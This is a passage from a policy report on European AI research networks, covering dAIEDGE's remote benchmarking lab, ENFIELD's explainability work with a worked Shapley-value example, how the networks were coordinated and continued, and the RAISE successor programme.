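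Pagani and colleagues report an F1 score of 80.6%, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. They also report a delay of 38 seconds and a power consumption of 21 watts, or about 800 joules per run if the power is constant. These figures make on-board processing look practical, but Pagani and colleagues do not give the score before compression, so it is unclear how compression affected accuracy. Their overview also reports that DeepEdgeSoC, a set of tools for putting neural networks on reprogrammable chips, made models about 10 times smaller and 22 times more energy-efficient, but it does not state the baseline.

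Comparisons of this kind are hard because every manufacturer has its own boards and software. Some chip makers let developers test models remotely, but only on their own products. In the industry benchmark MLPerf all participants follow the same procedure, but each tests its devices on its own premises. dAIEDGE's answer is the dAIEdge-VLab, a shared online laboratory with real boards from several makers, which Huguenin, Dupertuis and colleagues (2025), in *Online AI Benchmarking on Remote Board Farms*, describe in detail. A test has five steps:

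1. The user uploads a trained model on a web page and chooses a board and the software to run it.
2. A central server passes the request to a computer at the board owner's site, which loads the tools for that board.
3. This computer converts the model into a program for the board and installs it.
4. The board runs the program and returns measurements such as delay, memory use and power.
5. The server turns the measurements into a report for the user.

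The first boards ranged from a simple microcontroller to Nvidia's Jetson modules, and dAIEDGE later added chips that imitate the way nerve cells fire. When the VLab opened in January 2025, dAIEDGE restricted access to partners, relevant organisations and researchers. The early version ran models on random data, which is enough to measure speed and memory use but not accuracy. Huguenin and colleagues planned to add tests with real datasets later. A single laboratory would have had little reason to build shared infrastructure like the VLab, which makes it one of the better arguments for funding a network.

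More of dAIEDGE's research concerns trustworthiness than its focus on efficiency would suggest. Eight of the about twenty pieces of work covered in the 2026 overview by Pagani and colleagues deal with hardware faults or security. dAIEDGE's *Comprehensive report on edge AI requirements* (2025) defines trustworthiness in technical terms, as meeting requirements in a way that a person or tool can check.

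In one study of hardware faults, researchers flipped single bits in models that turn text into lists of numbers. Heat, radiation or a worn-out chip can cause such flips. In the standard 32-bit format, one wrong bit can turn 0.5 into a number with 39 digits. The researchers found that mainly one part of the models, the value tensor in the attention layers, was very sensitive to these errors. A designer could protect that part and avoid the overhead of protecting everything else.

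The security work starts from the fact that an attacker can pick up an edge device and take it apart. One design splits the key for model updates among several devices, such as drones. A drone needs the help of a set number of neighbours to open an update, so an attacker can't open one by stealing a single drone. In federated learning, which ELSA also studies, a combination of five defences cut attackers' success rate from over 70% to below 10–15%. This result applies only to the attacks the researchers tried. Unlike a certificate from randomized smoothing, it doesn't guarantee a limit on what a new attack could achieve.

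dAIEDGE's applications can raise safety questions of their own. Besides warehouse monitoring and parking, they include a thermal camera that a police officer could wear on the chest to detect concealed weapons. A false alarm could put an unarmed person in danger, and a missed weapon the officer. The overview gives no error rates for the system.

dAIEDGE ran three open calls. The first, in 2024, offered research stays to around ten people and drew 146 applications, which led to 36 full proposals from 21 countries, as dAIEDGE reported in early 2025. The second and third, both in 2025, were for solutions to industrial problems set by the network, and each offered up to EUR 600,000 for up to ten projects. If dAIEDGE spent all of it, the two calls passed on EUR 1.2 million, or 11% of the EU grant. In one of them, the security and reliability of models' predictions was among the three main subjects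 of the proposals, next to adaptive agents and weapon detection.

CORDIS lists about 90 publications and datasets for dAIEDGE. In January 2026 the network held a workshop in Krakow on a roadmap for generative and agentic AI at the edge (DFKI, *dAIEDGE hosts two strategic workshops at HiPEAC 2026 in Krakow*, 2026). Agentic systems plan and carry out tasks by themselves, and dAIEDGE was already developing warehouse robots of this kind. The network also scheduled two "innovation days" for small companies in Malta on 21 and 22 October 2026 (HiPEAC, *EEAI 2026 to take place in Malta on 19-21 October*), seven weeks after the end date on its grant record.

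### ENFIELD: four pillars and four sectors

ENFIELD divides its research into four pillars and applies it in healthcare, energy, manufacturing and space. Its newsletter explains what ENFIELD means by each pillar:

- Green AI reduces the energy that models use, for instance by quantisation and compression.
- Adaptive AI improves decisions in real time and keeps systems working when conditions change.
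- Human-centric AI makes decisions interpretable and fair.
- Trustworthy AI protects privacy and ensures compliance with the rules.

Technical work on trustworthiness is spread over three of the four pillars. In addition to the pillar with "trustworthy" in its name, adaptive AI includes robustness and human-centric AI includes interpretability.

Explanation is the most common form of it. Several publications listed in CORDIS's *ENFIELD* concern Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its inputs. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players. To calculate them for a model, the method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages over all possible orders. One of the entries is shapr, a software package by Nikolai Sellereite and Martin Jullum that takes into account that inputs are often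 related.

Suppose a model predicts an office's electricity use from the number of people present, x₁, and the number of computers switched on, x₂. Both are measured in standard deviations from their averages, and the model predicts 3x₁ + x₂ units above normal. On a busy day both equal 1, so the prediction is 4 units above normal. A method that ignores the link between the two inputs attributes 3 units to people and 1 to computers.

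Now suppose x₁ and x₂ are linearly related, with a correlation of 0.8. Someone who knows only that x₁ = 1 would expect x₂ = 0.8 and predict 3.8. Someone who knows only that x₂ = 1 would expect x₁ = 0.8 and predict 3.4. People therefore add 3.8 units if they come first in the order and 4 − 3.4 = 0.6 if they come second. The average is 2.2, which leaves 1.8 for computers.

The two answers differ because they measure different things. The 3 and 1 describe what the formula does with its inputs, but calculating them involves unlikely situations, such as a full office with the computers off. The 2.2 and 1.8 describe how much each input reveals about the prediction, including what the computers indicate about whether people are there. Anyone using the explanation to check a model for bias needs to know which kind it is. The amount of computation also grows quickly, since 20 inputs can form more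 than a million combinations. Jullum and colleagues presented faster methods in 2024. Even a perfect Shapley value only explains a prediction and does not make it right or robust.

Of about 60 works on the CORDIS list, roughly 18 have titles that point to trustworthiness in a technical sense. Half of these are about explanation, and the rest cover subjects such as robustness to attacks, bias, privacy and the detection of manipulated face images. About five works concern the energy or computation that AI itself uses, which is few for a network with "Green AI" in its name. More papers apply AI to heating, cooling and power grids. Others, including five on speech synthesis, are further from the programme. Titles are a crude guide, but they suggest that ENFIELD is mainly a network for applied AI.

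The list also slightly overstates ENFIELD's output, because it includes two papers published before the network existed. Sellereite and Jullum published their description of shapr in 2020, and one of the speech papers appeared in 2021, but CORDIS dates them 2025 and 2024.

By February 2025, ENFIELD had completed a first version of a framework for assessing safety and security risks, the deliverable closest to ELSA's concerns. CORDIS lists ENFIELD's research roadmap as a public deliverable but not this framework, so outsiders have little basis for judging it.

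ENFIELD used its open calls more for exchanging people than ELIAS and dAIEDGE did. CORDIS reports the numbers for the first half of the grant, and its *AI development across sectors, from healthcare to space* gives the targets.

| | By February 2025 | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers funded for exchanges | 36, in 28 projects | More than 76 |
| Small innovation projects | 9 | 18 |
| Publications | About 60 on the later CORDIS list | 180 |
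| New methods, datasets and prototypes | No total; three datasets and one patent application | More than 75 |

The exchanges and small projects were on schedule at the halfway point. Publications were behind, but papers usually come late in a project. The small projects dealt with specific technical problems from the four sectors. ENFIELD's examples include detecting manufacturing defects with little training data and developing a "safe intelligent agent" to manage a ship's energy use.

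ENFIELD held its final conference in Brussels on 7 and 8 July 2026, less than two months before its grant was due to end. DFKI's *dAIEDGE and ENFIELD discuss the future of European AI collaboration* (2026) describes two of the panels, one on research funding after the networks end and the other on robustness and continual learning in edge AI. In continual learning, models keep learning after they are deployed. Ovidiu Vermesan of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF represented dAIEDGE on the second panel and spoke about the challenges of running such adaptive systems outside the laboratory.

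## Coordination, continuity and the end of the grants, 2022 to 2026

VISION was responsible for linking the networks until August 2024. After that, no grant had this as its main purpose, although ELSA, dAIEDGE and ENFIELD had two more years to run and ELIAS had three.

### From VISION to Adra-e and AI4Europe

VISION received EUR 1,998,910 over four years, according to FBK's *VISION*. That was about 4% of what the Commission had offered the four networks VISION served. The partners included Hoos's university in Leiden, University College Cork and FBK, a research foundation in Trento.

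FBK helped the networks with third-party funding, which requires a group of researchers to act like a small funding agency. CORDIS's *Value and Impact through Synergy, Interaction and coOperation* lists a support package with template calls, conditions and evaluation manuals, covering each step from launching a call to awarding the money. VISION also designed a European PhD curriculum in AI and wrote a template for "theme development workshops", at which researchers and companies work out what an industry needs from AI. After VISION ended, ELIAS and ENFIELD held such a workshop on trustworthy AI in March 2026 with a newer project called ELLIOT, as ELLIS Unit Freiburg reports.

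VISION's grant was for the first four networks, but the community it supported grew to nine. The European Commission describes all nine as one group, which mapped European research in AI and robotics with VISION's help. The newest members, dAIEDGE and ENFIELD, spent the last two of their three years without VISION.

Two projects remained under the general Horizon Europe topic: Adra-e, with about EUR 4 million, and AI4Europe, with the larger grant for the AI-on-demand platform. CORDIS's *European coordination, awareness, standardisation & adoption of trustworthy European AI* lists the networks of excellence among the initiatives Adra-e should link up with, alongside pilots, data platforms and innovation hubs. Adra-e describes itself on CORDIS as the "operational arm" of the AI, Data and Robotics Partnership. The private side of that partnership is an association, Adra, whose five founders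 include CLAIRE and ELLIS.

*Support to partnership projects* (Villar, Linden and Piatkiewicz, 2025) describes what Adra-e did for individual projects. ELSA and euROBIN had their own slot at a launch event in October 2022. The three networks that started in 2023 appeared at a second event in February 2024, nearly six months after their start. More than 40 projects introduced themselves there in short recorded videos. Adra-e began compiling an address book of projects only in early 2024. Adra was supposed to lead this part of the work, but it had no secretary general when Adra-e began, so the company Atos took over.

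dAIEDGE was the only network with its own workshop at Future-Ready, a two-day conference in Brussels in February 2025. It presented its remote laboratory of edge devices and discussed how to connect the laboratory to other European platforms. A webinar on verifiable robustness and transparency in May 2024 was more of a missed opportunity. Nine ordinary research projects presented their methods there, but ELSA did not, although the subject is close to the centre of its research.

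HumanE AI Net used AI4Europe's platform to share LORE, a program that uses simple rules to explain the decisions of other models (AI4Europe's *Humane AI Net*). Sharing tools on a website is useful, but it does not bring people together to agree on a research agenda.

Adra-e and AI4Europe largely did what the Commission had asked of them, and the networks were a small part of that. The number of directories also grew. ELISE published a catalogue of nearly 100 research centres, VISION supported a map, and Adra-e built its address book and an online database of projects. A company looking for a partner laboratory therefore had several places to search, although the policy was meant to reduce fragmentation.

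Later coordination grants had other purposes. SCIANCE, whose members include DFKI and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, is setting up a secretariat for the use of AI in science (Constructor University's *SCIANCE in action*). SCIANCE belongs to RAISE, the Commission's next initiative, not to the networks.

### Who carried on

None of the four coordinators of the first networks went on to coordinate ELSA, ELIAS, dAIEDGE or ENFIELD. Paul Lukowicz, who led HumanE AI Net, spoke for AI4Europe at the 2024 webinar and ran a session on human-technology interaction at Future-Ready. Samuel Kaski of Aalto University, the principal investigator of ELISE, now works on the ELLIS Institute Finland, founded in 2025 as the second ELLIS institute (Aalto University's *New fundamentals ELLIS Institute Finland launches with bold scientific ambitions*). Linköping University, which coordinated TAILOR, had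 a role in Adra-e through Katrina Linden.

The table compares the members of three newer networks with those of HumanE AI Net (DFKI, *HumanE-AI-Net*) and the organisations that ran ELISE (ELLIS, *ELISE*). The numbers for ELIAS and dAIEDGE are minimums.

| | Also in HumanE AI Net (53 partners) | Also in ELISE (23 organising members) |
|---|---|---|
| ELSA (26 founding members) | 3: CINI, ETH Zurich, Inria | 4: CINI, ETH Zurich, Max Planck Society, Oxford |
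| ELIAS | At least 4: CSIC, Delft, FBK, Pompeu Fabra | None confirmed |
| dAIEDGE | At least 4: CNRS, DFKI, Fraunhofer, Inria | At least 2: Fraunhofer, FundingBox |

The count of ELSA founders that had been in ELISE is probably too low. ELISE also had affiliated organisations, and CORDIS lists addresses for them in Helsinki, Milan, Modena and Turin, and two in Genoa. Six more of ELSA's founders are based in the same places. If, as is likely, they are the same organisations, ten of ELSA's 26 founders had already been in ELISE.

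Most of the other overlaps are weak evidence of continuity. CNRS, Fraunhofer, Inria and the Max Planck Society are large bodies with many institutes or research centres, and CINI is a consortium of Italian universities, so the same name on two lists may refer to laboratories that have never worked together. DFKI coordinated both HumanE AI Net and dAIEDGE, but different people in different research departments led the two. The first networks were also so large that some overlap was almost certain. TAILOR alone had 54 full partners and more than 100 network members (Linköping University's *TAILOR*).

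Better evidence links ELISE to ELSA. ELISE originated from ELLIS, and ELSA "builds on and expands" ELLIS, according to its grant description on Research.fi. ELSA took over ELLIS's structure of research programmes, local units and a programme for doctoral students and postdocs. At the time of the application, this gave it access to more than 100 organisations and 337 selected researchers. ELIAS describes its origin in almost the same words. The 15 members it added in its latest expansion all came from ELLIS units, as its rules required. The two networks therefore continued an association that had existed since 2018 and did not depend on any one grant.

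CLAIRE's members coordinated three of the first four networks, but its influence is harder to trace in the second round. In *TAILOR*, ZHAW, a Swiss university in the TAILOR network, calls the network a "brainchild" of CLAIRE. Neither ELSA nor ELIAS grew out of CLAIRE in that way. CLAIRE kept a say through Adra, which advises on what the EU should fund, but this is different from having a network built around its own community.

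### What became of the first themes

TAILOR divided trustworthy AI into several dimensions, which CLAIRE lists. The later networks took up most of them. Safety and privacy became the subjects of two of ELSA's three programmes, and explanation is the main technical theme in ENFIELD's work on trustworthiness. ELIAS studies fairness, and both ELIAS and ENFIELD work on sustainability. Responsibility and reproducibility are covered less fully. ELSA's lawyers work on responsibility, and the 2022 topic set conditions on reproducibility.

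The newer networks took up TAILOR's subject more than its method. TAILOR aimed to combine three ways of building AI: learning from data, reasoning with explicit knowledge, and optimisation, which searches for the best solution under given constraints. A delivery company might use learning to predict traffic, optimisation to choose routes, and reasoning to rule out routes that break drivers' working-time rules. According to ZHAW, researchers in these three areas worked in largely separate communities, and TAILOR existed mainly to bring them together. dAIEDGE mentions hybrid methods in its objectives, but none of the newer networks has this combination as its central purpose.

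Later networks readily took up ELISE's approach. It started from machine learning, as the most prominent method in AI, and was open to other methods. ELISE's 2021 agenda already covered security, privacy and explainability, so ELSA could take these subjects further with much the same community. In its 2023 update, ELISE responded to the progress of large language models and tied its research more closely to EU policy.

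HumanE AI Net brought in psychologists and social scientists as well as computer scientists. Lukowicz argued in idw's *HumanE-AI-Net* (2020) that AI systems must "understand" people to behave appropriately around them. The newer networks mostly try to help people understand machines, as in ELSA's oversight programme and ENFIELD's work on explanations. A system can explain its output well while failing to detect that its user is confused or in a hurry. ELIAS comes closest to the older aim with its research on decision-making systems that take human cognition into account.

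Part of this theme moved from the networks to ordinary projects. In the same 2022 round, the Commission funded five such projects on AI for human empowerment, which Villar and colleagues describe as working on human feedback in the design of AI. These projects have their own consortia and end dates, so they can continue the research without preserving HumanE AI Net's community.

The networks also wrote a joint strategic research agenda. The 2024 edition has nine research challenges, including the use of AI and robotics to speed up research and the technical foundations of trustworthy AI. Safe and reliable foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) became a new priority. The European Commission regards the agenda as an important contribution to Adra's proposals for EU research funding, and ELSA lists the joint work among its contributions to policy. After the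 agenda came out in VISION's last year, Adra-e gathered suggestions for the partnership's 2025–2027 agenda from the whole field, including the networks.

The International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA) was the most ambitious attempt to build something that would last. It offered a standard PhD curriculum, summer schools, and exchanges for junior and senior researchers. The Commission counts it among the networks' achievements. However, ELSA and ELIAS put their doctoral work mainly into the ELLIS PhD programme, which already had supervisors and a selection process. ELSA reports that the programme received more than 300 applications on ELSA's subjects. ELIAS has paid for 100 research visits by doctoral students and postdocs, which total more than 20 years and average about two and a half months each.

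The ELLIS programme may well be better for machine learning students, since it is selective and includes time with a second supervisor. But AIDA came from networks that together covered most of AI, not only machine learning. Students working on planning or logic have less to gain from the change.

Paper counts are a poor measure of how much the first networks passed on. The European Commission credits them with close to 4,000 high-quality publications. The EUR 48 million on offer works out to about EUR 12,000 per paper, which would cover only a few months of a researcher's salary in much of western Europe. Other funders must have paid for much of this research, as they did for many of ELSA's papers.

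### The end of the grants

TAILOR, ELISE and VISION ended in August 2024. HumanE AI Net initially had three years of funding but organised a hackathon with dAIEDGE and ENFIELD after September 2023. Of the four newer AI networks, only ELIAS had a grant that ran beyond August 2026.

ELSA had the clearest plans for follow-up work. In April 2026 its listed follow-ups included ELLIOT, a Horizon Europe project on general-purpose models that handle several kinds of data. Another, ELLE, was in negotiation under the Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme, which funds researchers' training and mobility. ELSA had one more Horizon Europe proposal under review and was preparing one for the German research ministry. Its researchers also advise a Swedish centre on the cyber-resilience of AI systems and a French research cluster on security.

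This is a good record for a network in its last months, but each follow-up has its own subject and timetable. A laboratory that joins ELLIOT to work on multimodal models may have no money left for ELSA's benchmarks, which need maintenance to keep results comparable. ELLIS can keep the researchers in contact. It held a workshop with ELSA, ELIAS and ELLIOT in July 2026, and CISPA, ELSA's coordinator, also coordinates an ELLIS committee for the lighthouse networks.

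dAIEDGE and ENFIELD have no association of this kind so closely tied to them. Their future was one of the subjects of the July 2026 panel at ENFIELD's final conference. Alain Pagani of dAIEDGE and Georgios Spathoulas of NTNU, ENFIELD's coordinator, discussed it with Cécile Huet, head of the Commission unit for AI and robotics research. Also on the panel was Dimitrios Tzovaras of CERTH, the Greek centre that had led AI4Media. They talked about how the communities could outlive their grants, and about cooperation across countries and closer links with industry. DFKI reports no promise of money for either network.

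### RAISE and a different kind of network

By then the Commission had closed its call for a successor. RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is a virtual institute for both the use of AI in science and research on AI itself. Commissioners launched the pilot in Copenhagen in November 2025 (European Commission, *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’*, 2025). RAISE was still a pilot in June 2026, when the Commission was seeking members for an academic advisory board (ERA Portal Austria, *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board*, 2026).

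The plan had a mixed reception, according to Science|Business (*EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception*). RAISE has no new building and is meant to connect existing scientists, so it is closer to the lighthouse of networks than to the CERN for AI that CLAIRE had wanted. The Commission also planned EUR 28 million for networks of scientists who use AI in materials science, agriculture and environmental science, and kept the name "networks of excellence" for them.

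The Commission opened a single topic for research on AI itself, the pilot of the "Science for AI" pillar. This topic differs from the 2022 one in most respects. The official text is in CORDIS's *Apply AI*.

| | Networks topic, 2022 | RAISE "Science for AI" topic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | EUR 34.5 million for three grants | EUR 17 million for one grant |
| Members | Consortia under the usual rules | Leading institutes with a legal structure, dedicated facilities and many AI research teams |
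| TRL at the end | 4–5 | 4 |
| Role of outsiders | Third-party funding, up to EUR 60,000 each | Joint activities, after a call for expressions of interest |
| Doctoral training | No joint PhDs required | Jointly supervised PhDs and postdocs |
| Proposals | 13 | 4 |

Under the rule on members, virtual centres such as ELSA and ELIAS could not apply as institutes because they have no premises or permanent staff of their own, though many of their members could. A university can qualify if its AI branch meets the criteria, and every participant has to prove its excellence by objective measures. The Commission wants the winners to work as a distributed "European AI Institute", with a five-year research agenda that includes targets and milestones. It also asks them to work with the existing networks, most of which no longer had a grant by the time the result came out.

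A larger grant for fewer institutes addresses one weakness of the earlier networks, the small amount each partner received. ELIAS received EUR 11 million, which, shared equally among 35 partners over four years, comes to less than EUR 80,000 a year each, or roughly one researcher. Ten institutes sharing EUR 17 million could each employ several people on the same problem, depending on the length of the grant. RAISE is less open, however, because a strong small group at a university without a recognised AI institute can cooperate only if invited, whereas it could join ELSA or win EUR 60,000 from it.

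The Commission's priorities have changed too. The topic text focuses on technological sovereignty and the frontier of AI, and does not mention trustworthiness or safety. The winning institutes may still choose to work on them, and EU ethics rules apply in any case. But in 2021 the Commission devoted an entire network, ELSA, to safe and secure AI. ELSA's grant has ended, and this topic does not require any successor to continue that work.

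Four consortia applied by the deadline in April 2026, according to Ideal-ist's *Apply AI*. The Commission rejected one proposal as inadmissible and another as ineligible. The other two passed the quality thresholds, and each asked for about the full EUR 17 million. The winner scored 12.5 out of 15. Of the call's twelve topics, only two others funded a proposal with an equal or lower score, and each of those had received a single proposal. As with the networks of 2021, there was little competition because only a few large groups could answer the topic.

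A robotics topic in the same call drew more interest, with applications from eight consortia. The winner scored at least 14.5. The topic covers core skills for manufacturing robots and is supposed to build on euROBIN, according to another Ideal-ist page, *Apply AI*. Funded work on euROBIN's subject thus continues, but as a research project rather than a network.

The published results for the "Science for AI" topic do not include the winner's name. The Commission had informed the applicants by late November 2026, and Ideal-ist expects the grant agreement around 15 December.

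A much larger initiative may soon operate alongside RAISE. European countries have agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab with private partners, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. The lab will work on frontier models and should open in the second quarter of 2027 with more than EUR 1 billion, nearly 60 times the budget of the "Science for AI" pilot. CLAIRE had hoped for investment on this scale in 2020, but the lab is meant to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese models, and the networks have no announced role in it.
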